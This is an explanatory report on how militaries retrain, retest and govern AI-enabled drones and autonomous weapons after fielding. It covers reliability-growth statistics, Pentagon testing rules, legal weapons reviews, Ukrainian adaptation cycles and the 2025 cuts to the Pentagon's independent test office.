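The US Navy has tried, through Project AMMO, to speed up retraining of the models that underwater drones use to pick out possible mines in sonar and camera scans of the seabed. A model trained on one seabed may mistake rocks for mines on another. Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, quotes Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, as saying that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii.

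Verdict reports that the project began in 2022 because the Navy's models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. That autumn DIU chose five companies to build prototypes: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. Their tools track models, modify them and send them back to the drones. The Navy tried the tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the responsible Navy office, told ExecutiveBiz that people collected sensor data there, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators.

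Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the widely reported result, a 97% cut in update time, from six months to a few days. A 97% cut would leave about five and a half days. Other published figures differ. Domino Data Lab says retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, a case study of the company's work, gives two weeks for each. The figures may come from different stages of the project, or timing may have started at different points, for instance before or after people labelled the data.

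Even the slowest of these figures would be a large improvement. If an enemy changes its mines every three months, a navy that needs six months for an update will always be using an outdated model, while one that needs two weeks will be up to date most of the time. But these figures measure only speed, and a model updated in six days could be worse than the one it replaced. It matters more how many mines the updated models found and how many rocks they reported as mines.

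The tools moved into production in June 2024. In April 2026, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026) reports that the software lets the Navy monitor how well different models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. He was describing what the Navy could do, not a result from the strait. The Navy did not immediately comment.

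The Navy is also extending the idea to surface ships. In October 2026, Applied Intuition announced a contract, reportedly worth $25 million, to equip five destroyers with software that detects and tracks nearby vessels using ordinary and infrared cameras. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), an investor newsletter, the system sends selected clips ashore for retraining. If it sends only clips in which it detected a vessel, engineers will not see the fishing boats it missed.

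### How quickly repairs should reduce failures

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find failures and remove their causes. In the early 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that very different machines improved in a similar pattern. Larry Crow of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) later turned the pattern into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA:

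N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours, added up over all the drones. λ is the number expected in the first hour, and β describes the trend. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. If it is below 1, the drones are becoming more reliable, and if it is above 1, they are becoming less reliable.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6. Since 1,000^0.6 is about 63, the developer should expect about 32 failures in the first 1,000 hours. That averages one every 32 hours, but the average includes the early period when the drones failed most. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). At 1,000 hours it is 0.3 × 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.019 failures an hour (one every 53 hours).

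| Total hours flown | Expected failures so far | Mean time between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 32 | 53 hours |
| 10,000 | 126 | 133 hours |
| 100,000 | 500 | 333 hours |

Each tenfold increase in flying makes the drone only about 2.5 times as reliable. The most frequent faults appear first, so engineers fix them first, and each of those repairs prevents many failures. The remaining faults are rarer, so they take longer to find and fixing each one prevents fewer failures.

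Drones in field use build up flight hours much faster than a test team can, but those hours lower the failure rate only if the reports reach an engineer and the repairs reach the units.

Engineers estimate β from the times at which failures occurred. For n failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on during a total of T hours, the estimate is n divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ). Suppose a drone fails five times in 1,000 hours of flying, at 5, 40, 120, 300 and 700 hours. The logarithms add up to 12.2, so the estimate of β is 5/12.2, or 0.41. An estimate below 1 is consistent with the lengthening gaps between failures. With only five failures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.84, so the drone is probably improving, but engineers couldn't reliably predict how fast.

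A single curve also gives a frozen tablet the same weight as an attack on the wrong vehicle. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests tracking several measures over time, such as major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. Separate measures could show a drone's minor failures falling rapidly while its incorrect decisions stayed just as common.

### When the enemy or the theatre changes

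The guidebook warns that most reliability growth models do not account for changes in the environment. The formula treats the thousandth hour as comparable to the first, apart from the repairs made in between, but in war the environment often changes too.

In the example, the curve predicts about two failures between 1,000 and 1,100 hours. Suppose the enemy then introduces a jammer that brings down one sortie in ten. If each sortie lasts half an hour, the drones fly 200 sorties in those 100 hours and have about 20 extra failures. They now fail once every 4.5 hours instead of once every 53.

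An analyst who fits a single curve to all 1,100 hours will get a β of about 0.94 and a mean time between failures of about 22 hours. Both numbers are misleading. Months of repairs had removed many of the old faults, but the β makes it look as if they achieved almost nothing. And a commander who plans on 22 hours between failures will lose almost five times as many drones as expected. The analyst should separate the failures caused by the new jammer and start a new curve for flights that face it.

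A new theatre can have the same effect even if the enemy does nothing. If an army moves its drones from a temperate plain to a desert, 10,000 hours of earlier flying still provide evidence about the wiring and propellers, but very little about overheating.

Both armies in Ukraine keep changing the conditions that the other's systems face. Russian developers altered the software of small attack drones to counter Ukrainian jamming, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The Strategist reports that Russia has also begun mass-producing Supercam reconnaissance drones that detect an approaching interceptor and dodge automatically. An interceptor's success rate against earlier Supercams would therefore be a poor guide to its success against the new ones, even if the interceptor had not changed.

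### How fast updates reach Ukrainian units

In March 2024 Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that the battlefield had "maybe a six week learning cycle" (RUSI, *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race*, 2024). This is one researcher's informed judgement and is now more than two years old. More recent work suggests a similar or faster pace. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues warn that lessons about drones, AI and electronic warfare can become outdated within weeks (*Mapping the MilTech War*, 2026).

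How long a change takes depends heavily on what has to change. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses a trained model to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS found that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates every station remotely. The stations stay in place and are always connected to their developers, which makes them much easier to update than thousands of drones in dugouts.

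Some of the fastest drone repairs happen close to the front. Many Ukrainian units have workshops there, where engineers can watch a drone in use and update its software without sending it back to the factory, according to CSIS's *Closing the Loop*. American companies can wait several months for another turn on a test range. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* reports that Ukrainian approval and contracting also used to take years and now take months, or weeks for uncrewed systems.

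Suppliers differ widely in how quickly they turn field reports into changes. A May 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks found that the fast ones usually build their drones in or near Ukraine, send updates over the air and keep engineers in direct contact with frontline units. The slow ones freeze the design of each batch for months, test on their own ranges with their own pilots, and release software when their internal quality checks are complete. Companies that sell mainly to Western governments have less reason to invest in Ukrainian users.

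The slow companies' checks may still catch faults that a workshop would miss. A repair made in a trench can reach a crew the same day, but the engineer may have had no time for regression tests. If the workshop does not share the change, the next brigade will lose drones to the same fault, and the manufacturer will receive reports from drones whose software it doesn't recognise. The interviews behind much of this research describe what the quickest teams can do and do not measure how long brigades wait for a repair on average.

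Russia updates its weapons too. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reports that the maker of the Lancet loitering munition responds within weeks when operators identify a weakness, such as too little range. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* suggests that Russia generally innovates more slowly than Ukraine but mass-produces a change once it has proved effective. A Ukrainian fix that takes two weeks to write and six months to reach most brigades could therefore do less good than a Russian fix that takes two months to write and a month to distribute.

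Ruzic wants the United States to move faster, but he does not think it can copy Ukraine's system in peacetime. He argues that only a threat to the country's existence makes people accept the personal risks and loose rules that shorten adaptation to weeks. Other armies could adopt parts of Ukraine's system, such as placing engineers with units. He concedes that the Russian approach sacrifices some technical reliability and that secrecy limits what outsiders can verify about failure rates. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell how many of the fast updates were improvements.

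### How field experience changed the design

Some problems need more than a software update. In 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and Russia had roughly one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, according to RUSI research quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. Ukrainian and foreign developers responded by making their drones less dependent on radio signals.

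The American company Skydio had to replace its X2 drone with a new model because the X2 used fixed radio frequencies, which made it easy to jam. The company told CSIS that it had designed the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where opponents did little jamming. If so, testing the drone against those requirements would not have revealed the weakness, because the requirements were out of date. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

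Drones that navigate without satellites usually use cameras to track the ground as they move or to match it against stored maps and satellite pictures. At first, Skydio's version worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough detail from higher up. The company extended this to 300 metres, which is far more useful for reconnaissance. Ukraine's long-range attack drones need similar navigation to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

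In 2024, Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian range before trying it in combat. The drone passed, and Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defence battery. The range test reduced the risk of this flight, which exposed the drone to jammers that its developers had not chosen. However, this was only one mission, and the company's engineers were on hand.

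Fibre-optic control removes the radio link. Kostiuk and colleagues describe it as the result of a long series of measures and countermeasures. Ukraine used small commercial drones to spot Russian columns in 2022, and Russia responded with jammers on trucks. Ukrainian crews then added stronger antennas. By 2023 some jammers weighed as little as a kilogram, so individual soldiers and vehicles could carry them. Ukraine had experimented with fibre-optic drones since 2022 but struggled to produce enough, and Russia began making them in quantity in November 2024.

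A drone on a cable also gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. But Kostiuk and colleagues note that the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. The redesign removed one failure mode but made the drone easier to hit, and defenders have adapted by relying more on shooting drones down and on physical barriers.

Automatic guidance in the last seconds of flight lets a drone continue towards its target after losing contact with its operator. Many vehicles carry a jammer that works only within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone could fly most of the way and then lose the link just before impact. Hills can also cut the link as the drone descends. With the new guidance, the operator picks the target from farther away and the software flies the drone the rest of the way.

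CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Its interviews also suggest that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The drone count adds little independent support because it follows from the success rate. At a 12% success rate, a crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3. Highly skilled operators already succeeded 30–50% of the time without the guidance, so it may roughly double their success rate while multiplying a beginner's by five or more.

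These rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a published count of sorties. They also depend on what counts as a success, because the guidance can usually hit a tank but not always the part where a hit would destroy it. If two vehicles pass each other, the software may start following the wrong one, a mistake a human pilot might not make, and the operator cannot correct it once the link is gone.

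## When must a fielded or changed system be tested again?

A drone that receives new software every few weeks soon differs from the one that passed its tests. Each test result comes from one version of a system in one set of conditions. Suppose a scout drone has flown 300 test sorties without a failure, enough to say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of them. Its maker then changes the navigation software and flies ten more sorties without a failure. If the old flights still count, the upper bound on the failure rate stays just below 1%, but if they don't, the ten new flights show only that the drone probably fails on fewer than 26% of sorties.

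How much the old flights count depends on how likely the change was to break something. Suppose similar code fixes suggest a 5% chance that this one introduced a fault that crashes one flight in 20. A drone with that fault would complete 59 flights without a crash only about 5% of the time, so 59 clean flights after the change cut the chance of the fault from 5% to about 0.25%. If the maker instead retrained a model and puts the chance of such a fault at 50%, the same 59 flights cut it only to nearly 5%, and reaching 0.25% would take 117. Unless the maker keeps a record of how often its past updates caused trouble, the starting figures are guesses, and a team in a hurry has a reason to guess low.

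### Judging which results still hold

Testers can begin by listing what each test result depended on, such as a piece of software, a part or a climate, and then check which of these the change affected. The table shows this for four changes to the scout drone.

| Change | Results that probably still hold | Results to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Code fix: the air-pressure sensor takes over when the camera finds nothing to track | Recall of the vision model, strength of the airframe, radio range | Height control over water and land, landing, load on the processor |
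| Retrained vision model | Flight, radio and battery tests, unless the new model uses more power | Precision and recall in every condition, speed and heat on the drone's own processor |
| New thermal camera | Radio and navigation tests, if the camera causes no interference | Vision scores, balance, flight time, cooling, electrical interference |
| New theatre | Tests of wiring, workmanship and program logic | Heat or cold, radio range, navigation, vision scores on local scenes, resistance to local jammers |

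An army can easily overlook the new theatre, because the version number stays the same while much of the evidence stops applying.

Even a small code fix can have effects far from the lines that changed. According to Skeel, the Patriot's tracking failed because of a partial improvement to its timekeeping, which a tester would probably have assumed was harmless. A fix can also slow the processor and make an unchanged function run late. It is therefore safer to repeat every automated test after every change, and to use judgement only to choose which expensive flight tests to repeat.

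A retrained model is harder to divide into changed and unchanged parts, because training can alter any of the millions of numbers inside it. Testers can use differential testing, which means running two versions on the same inputs and treating each disagreement as a possible fault. If the old and new vision models disagree on 240 of 10,000 unlabelled field pictures, a person can check those 240 in an afternoon. If the new model is wrong on 60 of them, the testers can look for something those 60 pictures have in common, such as snow. The technique can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

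Small changes also add up. If each of 50 weekly updates has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A model may also lose one percentage point of recall in each of ten updates without breaking a rule that allows a one-point loss per update. Testers can catch this gradual loss by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full test instead of with the previous week's.

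### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests, Manual 5000.101, took effect in December 2024 and extends testing past the point when a system is fielded. The programme manager, the official responsible for buying and maintaining a system, must set criteria in advance for when the system needs new operational tests. The manual does not prescribe the criteria.

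For the scout drone, one criterion for retesting might be six or more losses in 100 sorties. If drones are normally lost on 2% of sorties, chance alone would trigger a new test in 1.5% of batches of that size. If the true loss rate had risen to 8%, a batch would trigger a new test 82% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms.

Test plans must also include a way to monitor the system for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. They must list the measures that need re-evaluation as sensors, data and threats change. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift in time. One way is to monitor the confidence scores the model gives its answers. Suppose that 10% of the objects it reported in tests scored below 0.6, but in a later week 100 out of 400 did, or 25%. Chance alone would rarely push the share above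 13%, so the images have probably changed. But a model can give a new decoy a high score, so people still have to check a random sample of reports by hand.

The manual also calls for support to return a fielded system to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, if it performs badly. This protects well against a faulty update. It is less useful when the update was a response to a new jammer, because the earlier version will still be vulnerable to it.

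The manual also says the test set hidden from developers should grow over time, and frequent updates make that more important. Suppose testers run 20 versions of a model on the same 400 hidden pictures, and every version has a true detection rate of 80%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 84% by luck. Developers who submit one version a week will reach 20 in less than five months. Testers can limit the problem by regularly replacing some of the pictures and telling developers only whether a version passed.

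The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the Department plans to add them when test procedures mature. This is a large gap because the manual would not cover an operational weapon whose software was trained with reinforcement learning, the method developers used to train the agents that flew dogfights in the X-62A.

### Testing after acceptance

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 goes further than the manual by recommending "post-acceptance testing", which continues after an armed force has accepted a system. It recommends this because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. The armed force would monitor the system through logs, telemetry and user comments, and regularly test it in realistic and unusual scenarios. It would also use red teams to try to make the fielded system fail. For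 example, a red team could try a new kind of decoy on the scout drone before the enemy does.

This kind of testing needs permanent staff and may take equipment away from units that are using it. The guidebook acknowledges both problems, but it also states that it is "not a directive", so a programme manager who is short of money can leave the testing out. It also advises recording acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment, which takes fewer resources and makes later decisions easier. If officials agreed beforehand that recall must stay above 75%, they can't as easily explain away a fall to 70%.

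### Directive 3000.09 on changed weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets stricter rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. After the first operational test, DOT&E directs the collection of data from the system. Any further change must go through appropriate testing, with automated tools wherever feasible, to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features.

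Under the directive, a new or revised operating state, such as searching, tracking, attacking or returning, needs its own tests when DOT&E directs them. A change in how the system can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Suppose an armed drone has always returned home after losing its radio link, and an update lets it go straight from searching to attacking instead. The update adds a new transition between existing states. If an operator previously had to select each target, the update also turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, which generally needs the same senior approvals as a new weapon.

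A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet differ so substantially that it falls outside what officials approved before. The directive does not define "substantially", so the need for new approval depends largely on how broadly officials described the weapon the first time. An approval for "armoured vehicles in Europe" would cover more updates than one for a particular tank in open country, but it would also need much more evidence to support it.

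The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so a weapon exempted from review should still be tested.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

These rules may soon change or may have already changed. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and in late July Just Security described the update as still pending. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for systems already in service.

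Another of its provisions could matter more for retesting. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without official knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a company that sends updates over the air could change a system overnight without telling testers, who then wouldn't know to retest it.

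Up to April 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no revision of the instruction that the manual implements. This is weak evidence that the manual is unchanged, because the log lists neither the manual nor the September 2025 guidebook.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn parts of the directive into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one service found that its drones turned the wrong way after losing satellite navigation, another service with the same software could retest its own. DOT&E would have to judge whether weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request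 for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A much smaller office would probably struggle to check more systems more often.

### Legal review of changed weapons

A change can also affect whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article does not define "new", so states disagree about when a modified weapon counts as new.

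In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes existing weapons whose modification alters their function, as well as weapons that passed a review and were modified later. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, and reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed forces intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and sets no minimum size for the modification.

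Taken literally, a rule that covers every modification would require legal review even when a programmer corrected a battery indicator. A rule limited to changes of function would miss some changes that matter to the review. For example, lawyers might approve a weapon partly because tests showed that it mistook civilian trucks for military ones in 1% of cases. If retraining raised that rate to 4%, the weapon's function would be the same, but the test result the lawyers relied on would no longer hold. A more workable rule would be to record which test results the legal review relied on, and to repeat the review when an update moves any of them outside an agreed range.

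Weapons that learn during use are a harder case because they can change after the review without anyone deciding to modify them. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That standard would be hard to meet with a weapon that kept learning in combat.

It is also unclear what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If governments accepted this, an update to a targeting program on a distant server could require a review even if the drones it directs were unchanged.

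International rules may eventually settle some of these questions. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules will be binding. The rules could well cover testing after changes, since guiding principles adopted at UN talks in 2019 made risk assessment part of the design, development, testing and deployment of such weapons. Those principles do not specifically address updates.

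### Retesting while the enemy adapts

Retesting an update thoroughly can take longer than the update stays useful afterward. At ten flights a day, a retest of 300 flights takes 30 days. If the enemy changes its jammers every six weeks, an update written on the day a new jammer appears will be useful for only 12 days after the retest. Sofia and colleagues use the term "lifecycle paradox" for the wider problem that armed forces buy hardware over decades, while its software has to change within days or hours.

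Delaying an update can also mean losing more equipment. Suppose an army flies 1,000 scout sorties a day and a new jammer brings down 80 of the drones. An update would stop these losses, but has a 5% chance of containing a fault that crashes one flight in 20. The army would lose an average of 2.5 drones a day if it released the update immediately, and 80 a day while it continued testing. The comparison is much harder if the possible fault would make an armed drone attack friendly soldiers.

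American officials have recently placed more emphasis on speed. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the military's counter-drone work, and a spokesperson for the task force responsible said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of guidance meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

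Automated regression tests are the easiest way to save time. After each update, a team can replay every recorded failure in simulation. This will show whether an old fault has returned but is much less likely to reveal a new one.

Officials can also approve a range of updates in advance. They might let the maker of the scout drone retrain its vision model without further permission, as long as the list of targets stays the same and recall does not fall by more than two points in any condition. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The limit on recall only works if tests can detect a drop that small. With 100 pictures of trucks in snow, a measured recall of 80% could be off by eight points by chance. Measuring it to within two points takes about 1,500 pictures, which an army may not have for a new theatre.

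Sofia and colleagues recommend a related approach, incremental certification, along with continuous checks on systems in use. They want developers to demonstrate it between 2027 and 2029 and to test the complete process under realistic operational conditions by 2030. Because this is still a research plan, armies that need updates now cannot rely on it.

Engineers can also keep safety functions separate from the software that changes most. An armed drone might have a separate processor that stops any attack outside a set area and that the vision model cannot overrule. The team could then update the model every week and leave the safety program unchanged for a year, provided it checks the connection between the two after each update. A small, stable program is also easier to verify mathematically. The guidebook recommends such proofs for safety requirements but warns that they can require too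 much computing for very large systems.

This separation protects only against dangers that the safety program can detect. The program can detect that a drone has left its area, but not that the drone has mistaken a tractor inside the area for a tank. The army still depends on the vision model to identify targets correctly, and that model is often the part that changes most and is hardest to retest.

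## How much testing should come before first use?

An army that updates a drone has to choose between a thorough retest and a quick release. The choice is larger when the whole system is new. The army can issue it early and let units find the remaining faults, or keep testing while soldiers do without. People disagree about how long testing should last, who should judge the results and which systems units can reasonably try out themselves, though hardly anyone argues for skipping tests altogether.

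### The case for fielding early

Delaying a useful system can lead to deaths. If a scout drone helps patrols avoid ambushes, more patrols may walk into them while the drone is still being tested. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, argues that a country fighting for survival can lose as much by fielding a system too late as by fielding it too soon. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

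Steckler reports that Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. When he asked a soldier about the risk of equipment failing at the front, the soldier replied, "We do not care about this at all." Units stop using whatever fails, and Ukraine loses little because its drones are cheap and plentiful.

Long testing doesn't guarantee a good system either. In 2011 the US military declared an urgent need for what became the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. It first flew in 2013 and went through six more years of development and testing before the Pentagon cleared it for operations in 2019. Accidents still grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

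Test results also become outdated as the enemy changes its jammers and tactics, and range tests cannot show how the enemy will respond once it has seen the new system.

The US defence leadership has adopted much of this argument. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times (2026). He seems to mean that the Pentagon should accept more bad purchases so that troops are less likely to fight without equipment they need. But a bad purchase also creates operational risk once a platoon relies on it.

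Companies add that failures are a normal part of rapid development, as Anduril did when it defended its crashes. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, also argues that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a world war. If so, delay does harm even in peacetime. Some small firms have fielded weapons quickly. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

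Early fielding has drawbacks that its supporters tend to pass over. It shows the system to the enemy, whose engineers can study the wrecks, perhaps before the system has done much good. Soldiers who see a drone fail in its first week may also refuse to use the repaired version. Even when officials can send out a software update in a day, commanders may not trust it enough to install it. Steckler describes a US warship captain who, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

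The Ukrainian example also applies to fewer systems than it seems to. Steckler thinks Ukraine's approach works for cheap drones that people still largely control. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and he says it still needs pilots partly because fully autonomous systems are unreliable.

### The case for more independent testing first

When users find a fault, they suffer the consequences, while the company that made the mistake may lose only a follow-on order. The company therefore has a reason to judge its own product leniently. The military office that bought it has a similar reason, since its officers' careers may depend on the programme.

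Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because of problems with earlier weapons. Troops in Vietnam had received the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and it malfunctioned in combat. The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, had failed in tests. In 1986 Congress also put the office in charge of live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley, an armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

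Some evidence suggests that independent oversight improves tests. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined the testing of 13 weapon systems and concluded that DOT&E's involvement had made realistic and thorough tests more likely. The Pentagon had proposed changing the office's practices to field weapons faster and more cheaply, so the present dispute is at least 29 years old. The study's conclusion is a judgement about selected cases that predate cheap drones, and it does not show how many lives the better tests saved.

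Rushing can also waste time. Lockheed won the contract for THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles, in 1992. Testing began in 1995, and several years of failures followed. Lockheed attributed them to rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not field THAAD until 2008.

Steckler's more recent example is the Switchblade, a loitering munition that costs about $100,000. He attributes its poor performance in Ukraine to limited initial testing, which left it unprepared for Russian jamming. Replicator, a Pentagon programme meant to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly, had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, and most of them were Switchblades. The programme therefore spent much of its effort on a weapon with a known weakness.

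Steckler, one of the main advocates of testing, wants the Pentagon to modernise it rather than eliminate it, and to match the effort to the system. A new fighter may need years of evaluation, while units can try out a cheap, software-driven drone in the field and get quick updates. He still wants even cheap systems tested: "if soldiers in combat are relying on it, testing matters."

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes ways to get more from the same testing time. Developers should work with operators from the start, when mistakes are cheapest to correct. The Pentagon should give testers and companies shared simulation tools that it has already checked, so that each programme doesn't build its own. CNAS also wants new safety rules for test ranges, because many current rules are meant to protect a crew. With nobody aboard, testers could let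 a drone get closer to crashing to learn how it behaves.

GAO auditors likewise found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies bring testers in too late. They made 13 recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated short tests and continuous advice from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, according to GAO. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)).

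### The Pentagon cuts its test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth reduced the Pentagon's capacity for independent oversight by ordering DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members and end its contractor support. His memo described "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support speed or efficiency. Defense One (2025) reported that he said the change would get weapons to troops faster and save $300 million a year, but did not say which functions would be cut or how the money would be saved.

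The savings would equal about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later requested for 2027, so speed is the more serious justification. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared the loss of an independent check. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed national missile shield, had at least partly triggered the decision.

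Published figures for the office's size before the cuts differ. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Defense One reported 94 employees, and the breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89.

| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
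|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained 15 positions, mostly for space and cyber. Land warfare has kept only 5 of its 19.

DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programme. In other cases DOT&E decided that a programme no longer needed oversight. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 99 removals. Its *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that they included operational testing of the Army's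 new rifle.

Each person has more work even though the list is shorter. Before the cuts, the four warfare areas had 62 positions for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per position. By January 2026 they had 28 positions for 173 programmes, or about six per position. This is a rough measure, since some programmes need far more attention than others.

Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports that they identified a particular gap in electronic warfare. That gap matters because jamming, a form of electronic warfare, caused the best-documented failures of American drones in Ukraine. The officers also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that manages the data. Cuts to secure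 workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

Fast-track programmes get even less oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets the armed services develop and field equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts, but by February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The services run their own tests, so the other 95 or so efforts may still be tested, but DOT&E isn't checking whether those tests are good enough.

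GAO concluded that the cuts limit how widely and deeply DOT&E can oversee weapons, and raise the risk that troops receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Its evidence comes largely from action officers, who have an interest in a bigger office. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that DOT&E had missed because of the cuts, but 13 months after the cuts is too early to expect such findings, because many of the affected weapons have yet to see combat.

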